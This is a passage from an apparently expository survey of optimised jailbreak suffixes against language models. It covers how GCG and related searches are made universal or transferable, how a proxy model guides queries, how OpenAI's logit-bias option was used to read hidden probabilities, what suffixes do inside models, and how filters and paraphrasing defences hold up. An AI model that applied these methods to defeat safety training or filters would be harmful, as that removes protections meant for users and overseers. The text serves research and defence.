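| Attack | Type of search | Uses human-written jailbreak text | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and random search | Random | Yes | 82% | 98% | 89% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided | No | 36% | 70% | 28% |
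| AutoDAN | Genetic | Yes | 1% | 67% | 22% |
| BEAST | Beam | No | 3% | 32% | 10% |

Human-written text doesn't explain the whole ranking, since AutoDAN also uses it but almost never succeeded on Llama 2. Limits on wording may explain part of the ranking. BEAST can choose only tokens that a language model considers plausible, and AutoDAN works with fragments of sentences, whereas random search and GCG can use any token at any position.

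## Universal suffixes, transfer and proxy models

In their basic form, GCG and random search look for a suffix that works for one request on one model. Researchers have extended the search in three ways that people often confuse. A universal suffix works on many different requests. Transfer occurs when a suffix found on one model also works on another. In proxy-guided search, the attacker keeps querying a hidden model and uses an accessible model, the proxy, only to choose which candidates to send to it.

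| | What the suffix has to work on | What the attacker needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Universal suffix | Many requests to one model | Gradients or probabilities during the search |
| Transfer | A model that played no part in the search | Nothing until the suffix is finished |
| Proxy-guided search | One request to one hidden model | Output probabilities during the search |

A suffix might work on nearly every request to Llama 2 but fail on every other model, or it might work on five models but for only one request.

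Universal attacks began with images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, barely visible change could make a classifier mislabel most natural images, and that the change also worked well on other classifiers. Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to text in 2019 with universal triggers.

### Adding up the losses

To find a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target prefix. To encourage transfer, the attacker also adds up the losses on several models:

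minimise Σ Lₘ(xⱼ, q) over the suffix q

Here Lₘ(xⱼ, q) is the affirmative-start loss for request xⱼ on model m, and the sum covers every chosen request and model.

Suppose the two requests are for a limerick about a teapot and a name for a grey cat, and the search compares two suffixes on one model.

| | Loss, limerick | Loss, cat's name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Suffix B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

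Suffix A gives the limerick's target prefix a probability of 67%, but the other prefix only 2%. Suffix B gives them 33% and 27%. A search that minimised only the limerick's loss would keep A, while one that minimised the total loss would keep B. If the two columns held losses for the same request on two models, minimising the total would favour a suffix that works on both.

Zou and colleagues combined the requests at both stages of a GCG step. They limited the size of each request's gradient and summed the gradients to shortlist swaps, then summed the exact losses to choose between candidates. They began with one request and added the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using every request from the start.

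An attack can add gradients across models only if the models share a vocabulary, because each gradient has one entry per token in the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues therefore combined models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, which use the same tokens. A gradient-free search doesn't have this restriction, since each model can split the text into its own tokens and return a loss.

Nothing in the total rewards success on requests or models outside it. Researchers have to test for that separately.

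### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 25 AdvBench requests. It worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 held-out requests. The figures for Vicuna-7B were 100% and 98%. The drop on Llama 2 is small, since 88% is 22 of the 25 requests and 21 would have been 84%.

The result also shows that separate searches were missing working suffixes. GCG had succeeded on only 56% of requests to Llama 2 when it searched for a suffix for each request separately, but if a single suffix works on 84% of new requests, at least 84% of them have a working suffix. Sitawarin and colleagues called the gap counter-intuitive, since satisfying 25 requests at once should not be easier than satisfying one. Their improved version of GCG closed most of the gap, producing the exact target prefix for 80% of individual requests within the usual 500 steps.

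AdvBench is repetitive, so the held-back requests may have closely resembled the ones used in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of AdvBench's instructions contain the word "bomb". They optimised suffixes on 25 requests from a more varied subset of 50, then tested them on the other 25 and on four further collections, which included requests for hate speech and questions on controversial topics.

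On four models trained to refuse by supervised fine-tuning alone, the suffixes worked better on the 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. They also worked well on three of the other collections and less well on the fourth. Repetition in AdvBench therefore doesn't explain universality, at least on weakly protected models. The judge checked whether replies were harmful but not whether they answered the request, so some successes may have been useless to an attacker.

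Suffixes optimised for a single request are much less dependable on others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tried 2,000 such suffixes on 20 requests to Llama 3.2 1B. Only 1.4% of the combinations worked. On Qwen2.5 3B, suffixes carried over to other requests far more often. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others.

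### The 2023 transfer results

To test transfer, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on those models plus two Guanaco models. They made a fourth by joining the three. The table gives attack success rates for 388 new requests to the commercial models of 2023.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
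| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% | 1.3% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the last row. The paper is not consistent about it, since its text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

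The last row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it, which can only raise the rate. If four suffixes each worked on 30% of requests independently, at least one would work on 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of them. Real suffixes tend to succeed on the same requests, so the gain is smaller. On GPT-4, the three rates in the middle rows would combine to 65% if the successes were independent, but all four suffixes together reached only 46.9%.

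PaLM 2 was also at a disadvantage because its replies varied from run to run, so Zou and colleagues checked eight each time and counted a success if any was harmful. The 66.0% therefore reflects up to 32 replies per request. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being harmful, about one in three requests would count as a success after eight replies, which is close to the rates for single suffixes.

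Counting a request as a success if any of four suffixes works is a fair measure of the risk from someone who will try each in turn, but it overstates how reliably a single suffix transfers. On GPT-4, a single suffix worked on about a third of requests at best.

The joined suffix did far better than any single suffix on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the long input and returned a request for clarification. Attacks on Claude 2 succeeded on only eight requests (2.1%).

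### Overfitting to the source models

A longer search did not always produce a suffix that transferred better. In the four-model run by Zou and colleagues, the loss on the source models fell steeply in the first half and slowly in the second. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half but then declined.

Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Early changes to the suffix probably exploit weaknesses that many models share, while later ones exploit details of the source models. The loss doesn't show when this shift happens because it is computed only on the source models.

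Nurlanov and colleagues found a similar trade-off with suffix length in their gradient-free search. Longer suffixes worked best on Llama 2, the source model, but shorter ones transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. More free tokens seem to let the search fit one model's peculiarities more closely.

### Did Vicuna's training explain the transfer?

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggested that this made it an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5, the model to which their attack transferred best. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and research on image models had already shown that attacks transfer better between distilled models than between unrelated ones. If Zou and colleagues were right, the attack's success rate against Claude 2 might have been low only because nobody had used a model trained on Claude 2's outputs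 to develop the attack.

The conjecture does not explain all the results. The attack succeeded about as often on Claude 1 as on GPT-4, and it worked on PaLM 2, although Vicuna was not trained on conversations with Claude or PaLM. Zou and colleagues thought models trained on similar text might share some weaknesses anyway.

They proposed testing the idea by distilling other commercial models. In their own partial test, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better than the other suffixes they compared. But they averaged the result over several commercial models, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from Claude.

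Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a more direct test on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers, using only harmless instructions. Jailbreaks then transferred better from the imitator to the model it had imitated, including attacks optimised specifically on the imitator. This is good evidence that distillation can increase transfer, but it doesn't show how much of the 2023 result on GPT-3.5 came from distillation.

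### Weak and uneven transfer

Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models. Their title calls triggers "not universal", meaning that they do not work across models. They used three of Zou and colleagues' combinations of source models and ran three searches for each. They subtracted the success rate without a suffix, so a model that already answered harmful requests would not count as a case of transfer.

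Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Transfer was very poor on the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, which developers had trained for safety using preferences between replies. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

They then searched on the preference-trained models. The resulting suffixes did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. These results are weak evidence about transfer, because many of the suffixes barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. On the larger Llama 2, the average gain was 4 percentage points after searches of up to 24 hours.

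Models that had learned to refuse by imitating a robust model were much easier to jailbreak. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests without an adversarial suffix on average, about as few as Llama-2-7B-Chat, but GCG jailbroke it within the first few steps.

Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes in most runs or for most models, not that such suffixes don't exist. Their results are compatible with the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues, because the earlier study concentrated on a different set of models and reported the better of two suffixes, or any success among four. Both studies found strong transfer to GPT-3.5, which makes GPT-3.5 a poor guide to how well suffixes transfer to other models.

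Nurlanov and colleagues later found higher but still uneven transfer. Their best success rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, all models from 2024 or earlier. They allowed up to 20 prompts per request, which raises the rates in the same way as counting a success with any of four suffixes.

They attribute the improvement to searching on several models with different vocabularies. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was between 51% and 71% with one source model and 82.9% with three. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4 Turbo. The combination that did best on the other two targets scored 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, lower than Llama 2 alone, and the 22.0% came from a different combination. The test set appears to contain 41 requests, so those two figures differ by only four requests.

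Unlike Meade and colleagues, Nurlanov and colleagues found that a preference-trained source model helped. Suffixes from Llama 2 alone transferred better to all three commercial models than suffixes from Vicuna alone. The results may differ because Nurlanov and colleagues submitted only prompts that had already worked on the source model, while Meade and colleagues tested whatever each search produced.

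Few results exist for newer commercial models, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports success rates below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 combinations per model, enough to measure which properties of a request or suffix were associated with success.

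A suffix was more likely to transfer to other requests if it pushed the model's internal state further from the pattern associated with refusal. With the other measured factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and 37 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between requests was a much weaker predictor, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in success. On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the suffix, and requests that triggered the refusal pattern strongly were the hardest to attack.

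This link is partly unsurprising because Ball and colleagues measured the push with the suffix already attached to the new request, just before the reply, when a model about to comply should already look different from one about to refuse. The push is also more useful for describing suffixes that work than for finding them. When they rewarded it during the search on Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and too strong a reward lowered it.

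Suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen much more often than suffixes from Qwen transferred to Llama 3.2, which was the harder model to attack. So few transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that Ball and colleagues could not identify any reliable predictor of success.

Angell and colleagues looked at transfer between 20 open models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 33 kinds of jailbreak, so their findings concern jailbreaks in general and not only optimised suffixes. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed the 100 others that each model represented as closest to each prompt. The similarity of the models is the overlap between their lists:

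similarity = pairs listed by both models ÷ pairs listed by either model

If two models' lists of 100 neighbours for a prompt share 50, the lists contain 150 different neighbours and the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33.

When two models were similar, a jailbreak's average score on one predicted well whether it would work on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

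This ranking measure gives the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the target model had scored higher on the source model than one that failed on the target. It can be high for two models even if very few jailbreaks work on either, so a high value doesn't mean that an attacker would usually succeed.

### Using a proxy to guide queries

Proxy-guided search uses the target model's output probabilities to correct a suffix during the search, whereas a transferred suffix is fixed before it is tried on the target. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) observed in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that only the shortlisting stage of a GCG step requires access to the model's internals. A proxy can therefore shortlist the candidates, and the target supplies the exact loss of each one. If the proxy ranks candidates badly, the attacker wastes queries but does not mistake a bad suffix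 for a good one.

Sitawarin and colleagues developed a similar attack, PAL, at about the same time. They used Vicuna-7B as the proxy and tested PAL on the same 50 requests as their random search, with the same query limit and human judges. PAL's best success rates were 84% on one 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74% on a later version and 48% on Llama-2-7B, which they treated as a hidden model. The rate for random search on Llama 2 was 26%, so the proxy's guidance nearly doubled it.

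Sitawarin and colleagues also tried training the proxy on the target's replies during the attack. The success rate rose by 6 and 4 points on the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell by 6 on Llama 2. These differences are only two or three requests each, so the training had no clear benefit.

In most successful attacks, the model did not reproduce the target prefix exactly. The later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only 6 of 37 successful attacks. In others, it agreed in different words or began directly with the harmful content.

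Hayase and colleagues tried to make the model produce an exact harmful string, which is a harder goal. When they optimised suffixes on one open model and tried them on another without feedback from the target, none succeeded in any of four pairings. When they used queries to the target, the success rate on Vicuna 7B was 79.1% with the same model as the proxy and 38.8% with Vicuna 13B as the proxy. A poor proxy therefore lowers the success rate considerably, but far less than having no feedback from the target.

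They also attacked a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Within a budget of 20 cents per string, they succeeded on 86.0% of 574 strings. The search accounts for only part of this success, because their choice of starting text produced 28% of the strings before any search. When they started from random text instead, only 2 of 20 attempts succeeded.

A model can be a useful proxy without being a good source for transfer. The proxy in this experiment was Mistral 7B, a base model with no safety training. A jailbreak optimised on it would be unlikely to transfer because the model has no refusals to overcome, but the model could still help to predict which changes would make a string more likely on the target.

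Both attacks relied on an option in OpenAI's interface that let users raise the score of a chosen token. The interface reported probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which usually left out the one the attacker wanted. The researchers raised that token's score to bring it into the list, then corrected for the increase to recover its real probability.

In March 2024, OpenAI changed the interface so that raising a token's score no longer affected the reported list. This made the method obsolete on that service, because an attacker could no longer measure the search's progress when the target word was missing from the list. The change did not stop searches whose target word was already listed, as it often was in the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Hayase and colleagues noted that a much more expensive way to infer the probabilities still worked in May 2024. They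 gave no reason for OpenAI's change.

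## What an optimised suffix does inside the model

A search can find a working suffix without revealing why it works. Researchers who have the weights can investigate by recording what the model computes as it processes the suffix. They can also alter those computations and check whether the attack still works.

### Attention and activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations, and each layer updates them. Part of the update uses only the token's own activations, and the other part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention assigns a weight to each token it draws on. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the input leaves less for the rest.

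The chat template ends the prompt with a few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. These tokens are the same for every request, but the model predicts the first word of its reply from the activations at the last one. The request and the suffix can affect that word only through information that attention carries to that position.

### Tracing the path from the suffix to the reply

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how GCG suffixes affect these last template tokens. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single AdvBench request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. They defined a suffix's universality as the share of instructions on which it succeeded, according to the StrongREJECT judge. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the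 strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

In the first causal test, they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Nearly all the attacks failed when the last template tokens were blocked off from the suffix, but blocking off the opening words of the reply only occasionally made an attack fail. Reply tokens can also draw on the suffix directly, but this was evidently not enough by itself to make most attacks succeed.

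In the second test, which ran in the opposite direction, Ben-Tov and colleagues formed 300 pairs of prompts, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction. They copied the output of the attention step at the last template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, leaving the failed prompt itself unchanged. This made the failed attack succeed in most pairs. Also copying the activity at the first few reply tokens helped slightly more, and going further added little.

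Both prompts contained the same instruction, so only the suffix could have made the copied activity differ. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the suffix has most of its effect just before the reply starts, which fits the idea of shallow safety alignment. They don't show what information the suffix sends there.

### How much the suffix dominates

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the information reaching the last template token comes from the suffix. At each layer, attention adds a list of numbers to that token's activations, and this list is the sum of contributions from all the tokens it draws on. The dominance of the suffix is its share of the total:

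dominance = (contribution · total) ÷ (total · total)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so a contribution counts only to the extent that it points the same way as the total. Suppose the request for a limerick about a teapot contributes (0.5, −0.5), the suffix (3, 2) and the template (0.5, 0.5). The total is (4, 2), and the dominance scores are 0.05 for the request, 0.80 for the suffix and 0.15 for the template.

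In one comparison using the same harmful instruction, a GCG suffix dominated the later layers, while a filler suffix of exclamation marks did not. With the GCG suffix, the instruction's contribution began to fade in fairly early layers and almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

They repeated the measurement on 30 instructions with six kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting requests and a hand-written jailbreak that demanded agreement. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. The hand-written jailbreak did not show the same effect, so heavy dominance may be particular to optimised suffixes, and other jailbreaks may not need it.

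More universal suffixes also tended to dominate more. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Ben-Tov and colleagues chose that layer using 10 instructions and found a similar correlation on 20 others. The trend persisted when they measured dominance only in attempts that ended in refusal, so it is not just a by-product of successful attacks looking different inside the model. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

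### More than an agreeable opening

Many GCG suffixes do more than make the model open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled the response with such an opening, these suffixes still raised the success rate above what the same opening achieved with a filler suffix.

Blocking the path to the template tokens also made more than 60% of these prefilled attacks fail for most suffixes. When Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with neutral tokens or "Sure" instead of the full prefilled phrase, blocking the path still made nearly all the attacks fail.

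The suffix therefore changes something at the end of the prompt that continues to affect the reply after its opening words. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that a model's state before the reply often predicts whether it will refuse. But blocking the path stopped fewer attacks when the full opening was in place, which suggests that the opening can also help an attack succeed without the suffix.

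### The refusal direction

Dominance measures how strong the suffix's contribution is, not what it means to the model. Another line of research looks for a pattern of activity linked to refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one set of average activations from the other:

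refusal direction = average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and only the first number would matter for refusal. Real models have thousands of numbers per token. Arditi and colleagues calculated a candidate direction at every layer for each template token after the instruction, then kept the one that best controlled refusal with the least effect on other behaviour.

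Arditi and colleagues tested the direction on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. These opposite effects are strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusals in these models. Arditi and colleagues caution that its meaning is unclear, and that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

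To see how a suffix affects this direction, they ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with one adversarial suffix and with random suffixes of the same length. The direction stayed strongly active with the random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced its activity to about the level seen on harmless instructions.

They also examined the eight attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that contributed most to the direction. These heads normally attended to the instruction, but the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself. This links the two accounts, since a suffix that draws attention away from the harmful instruction could leave the model with too little of the signal that triggers a refusal. The evidence for this link is thin because it comes from one suffix on one small model.

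Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found a similar shift in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divided the attention each model gave to the harmful request during a GCG search by the attention it gave to the same request without a suffix. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to 0.3 at the end. Adding any suffix takes some attention from the request, which may explain why the ratio began below 1. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the later fall must have come from the choice of tokens.

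Attention to the request also fell under AutoDAN and under an attack that fills the prompt with example conversations. As Hu, Chen and Ho replaced more of the attack text with a placeholder, attention to the request recovered and the attacks succeeded less often. But replacing the text also changes the attack's other effects on the model, so this experiment can't show that the loss of attention caused the attacks to succeed.

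### Does the model still recognise harm?

The request must still influence the reply, or the model could not answer it. This may be because the reply tokens can draw on the request directly. The suffix may therefore weaken the signal to refuse without hiding the request's subject, or even its harmfulness, from the model.

Studies differ on how much of the harm signal survives an optimised suffix. Arditi and colleagues note that earlier work led by Andy Zou, the first author of the GCG paper, found that suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. This seems to conflict with the drop they saw in the refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes work that could reconcile the two results. In 2025, researchers found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and another for refusal at the tokens after it,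 and showed that each could be changed separately. A model could then still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppressed its refusal.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked for changes in many concepts at once. They had language models write pairs of stories about 1,036 concepts and their opposites, such as honesty and deception, and used the difference in activations as a direction for each concept. On three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, GCG-style suffixes shifted the activations towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. The shift was already present at the last token before the reply.

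Pushing the activations in the opposite direction made the replies less harmful. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, where 1 is the most harmful.

| Model | Attack alone | Pushed back along safety directions | Pushed along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |

On Qwen3, random directions produced a third of the reduction, so part of the effect came from disturbing the model. On Llama 3.1, random directions did almost nothing, but the safety directions also had a smaller effect. The models still refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests. The intervention shows that the safety directions can counter the attack, but it doesn't show that the suffix works through them, because a strong push towards safe behaviour might stop an attack that works in some other way. Scherbakov and colleagues add that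 activity along one direction can come from a related concept.

### Refusal as a distributed process

Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and replies that a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals were more like one another than like the rest. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of refusal features that the kinds share, with other features shaping the style of each kind. A single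 direction could therefore control much of a model's behaviour without being its whole refusal mechanism.

Even that limited control largely disappeared in gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that reasons before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that erasing a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance. Erasing a direction from the end of the reasoning had no effect, and erasing one averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. In another model, OLMo 3, many attention heads contributed to the decision to refuse. Cakar and colleagues also suggest that refusal is spread across layers and token positions, but they tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, relied mainly on a search for refusal phrases, and acknowledge another possible explanation for their result.

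Even on older models, the refusal direction explains only part of a suffix's success. Ball and colleagues combined their measure of the push away from refusal with measures of how strongly the request activated the refusal direction and how far the suffix moved the activations in unrelated directions. Together, the three measures explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen2.5 3B, 59% on Llama 2 7B and 50% on Vicuna 13B, but only 19% on Llama 3.2 1B. Movement in unrelated directions was associated with more success on two of the models and less on the other two.

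### Which tokens matter

An optimised suffix looks like noise, but some of its tokens contribute more than others. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find nonsense prompts that had the same effect as ordinary, mostly harmless ones on 17 open models and a small model they had trained on children's stories. They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

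One token usually mattered far more than the rest. In one prompt for the story model, removing the final full stop changed the predictions by 16.23 on the study's scale, while removing the next most important token changed them by 2.75. The most influential token was often a punctuation mark, though nouns made up the largest share of tokens overall. Ordinary prompts showed a similar reliance on a few tokens.

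The nonsense prompts did use more tokens that were rare in the training data, though Melamed and colleagues could check this only on the two models whose training text they had. They suggest that a model learns less about rare tokens, which might give those tokens a stronger effect during the search, but they did not test this.

A simple classifier could tell nonsense prompts from ordinary ones by the model's activations. Setting the distinguishing activations to zero usually harmed both kinds of prompt about equally, although Melamed and colleagues had expected it to harm the nonsense prompts more. The activations that distinguish a prompt are therefore not necessarily what makes it work.

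In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that made Llama 2 and Vicuna models produce exact passages, such as the first sentence of a Wikipedia article. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and removing all the punctuation broke 97%. A jailbreak suffix may still work after more changes, because any compliant reply counts as a success.

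The prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens such as "wiki" that did not appear in the target sentences. This suggests that the search exploited associations the model had learned from its training text. On average, the prompts shared about two tokens with their target, but those that shared more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

Cherepanova and Zou also found harmful passages easier to produce than ordinary ones. On Llama 2 7B, they succeeded with 55% of harmful strings, 40% of Wikipedia sentences and 20% of sentences from corporate emails. They suggest that safety training does not carry over to nonsense inputs. The comparison is weak evidence, because the harmful strings were also among the most predictable texts, and predictable texts were easier to produce in general.

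*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found that a few tokens in adversarial suffixes had most of the influence on features linked to refusal. GCG did not work on either of the two models studied, so the suffixes came from an existing collection.

### How far the evidence extends

The strongest tests changed something inside the model and observed the result, but most used small models. The table separates these interventions from comparisons and correlations.

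| Finding | Type of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The suffix acts through the last template tokens | Intervention | Gemma 2 2B |
| More universal suffixes dominate more | Correlation | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| One direction can control refusal | Intervention | 13 models, 1.8B to 72B |
| A suffix suppresses that direction | Comparison with random suffixes | Qwen 1.8B, one suffix |
| A larger push away from refusal goes with success | Correlation | Four models, 1B to 13B |
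| Attention to the request falls during the search | Comparison of early and late suffixes | Four models, 7B to 9B |
| Pushing back along safety directions reduces harm | Intervention | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |

The attention-hijacking account has the best causal support as an explanation of GCG suffixes, because the experiments testing it intervened on the path from the suffix itself. Weakening the strongest attention contributions also made GCG less successful on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the account has some support beyond Gemma 2. The refusal direction has causal support on many more models, but mainly as an explanation of refusal. The evidence that suffixes succeed by suppressing this direction is mostly comparisons and correlations.

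Neither account has much support on large or recent models. Experiments on refusal included models with up to 72 billion parameters, but those on suffixes stopped at 13 billion. Successful suffixes are also harder to find, and therefore to study, on models that resist GCG. The gpt-oss-20b result is a particular reason for caution, because a method that controlled refusal in 13 earlier models had almost no useful effect on this one, which reasons before answering.

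## Defences and how they hold up

A defence against an optimised suffix can act on the prompt before it reaches the model, on the model itself, or on the reply before the user sees it. Nearly all the defences below reduce the success of ordinary GCG. They differ in which other attacks they stop, what drawbacks they have, and how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

### Filtering improbable text

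GCG suffixes are usually nonsense, and a language model gives nonsense a low probability. A perplexity filter runs a model over the prompt, averages the negative log-probabilities of the n tokens and blocks the prompt if the average is above a threshold T:

block if −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) > T

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative natural log of the token probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 have an average of 1.11 and a perplexity of about 3. Four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each have an average of 6.91 and a perplexity of 1,000.

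A long, ordinary request can hide a short adversarial suffix from a filter that averages over the whole prompt. If 80 normal tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2 and 20 suffix tokens have an average of 7, the average for the whole prompt is only 3. Some filters therefore check the prompt in short windows and block it if any window is too improbable.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the perplexity filter on GCG prompts for five open models. The windowed filter caught every attack, and the simple one let through 1% of attacks on one model. But the filters blocked 9% and 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and 15% and 11% when Vicuna computed the probabilities. That is too many harmless requests for a service to refuse, so Jain and colleagues suggested sending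 flagged prompts to further checks instead.

The filter measures how unusual a prompt's wording is, not what the prompt asks for. Jain and colleagues set the threshold so that every plain AdvBench request would pass, and a fluent hand-written jailbreak can also pass because its wording is ordinary too.

Jain and colleagues also tried to defeat the filter by adding its score to GCG's loss, but the two aims were hard to satisfy together. The best of three versions succeeded on 52% of requests, but only 32% of its prompts got past the windowed filter. They thought filters might work better for text than they had for images, unless someone found a stronger optimiser. The gradient-free search by Nurlanov and colleagues later had some success against such a filter.

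### Rewriting or disturbing the prompt

An optimised suffix depends on its exact tokens, so changing them often makes it fail. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | GCG | GCG with paraphrasing | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

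Paraphrasing the prompt removed nearly all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which had no real safety training and answered most harmful requests even without the suffix. Paraphrasing needs an extra model run for every prompt, and it lowered the quality of replies to harmless instructions by about 10% to 15%.

An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can attack it too. Jain and colleagues optimised an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser return all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser is hidden.

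A milder method splits some tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests with no attack added rose from 6% to 11%. Vicuna had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens and did so less reliably when the tokens changed.

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the replies. The model has to run once for each copy. In a small test on 64 HarmBench requests, *Representation Noising* (2024) found that SmoothLLM and paraphrasing worked against GCG but generally made other attacks more successful. A service that adopted either defence because of its GCG results could have become less safe overall.

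### Training against GCG

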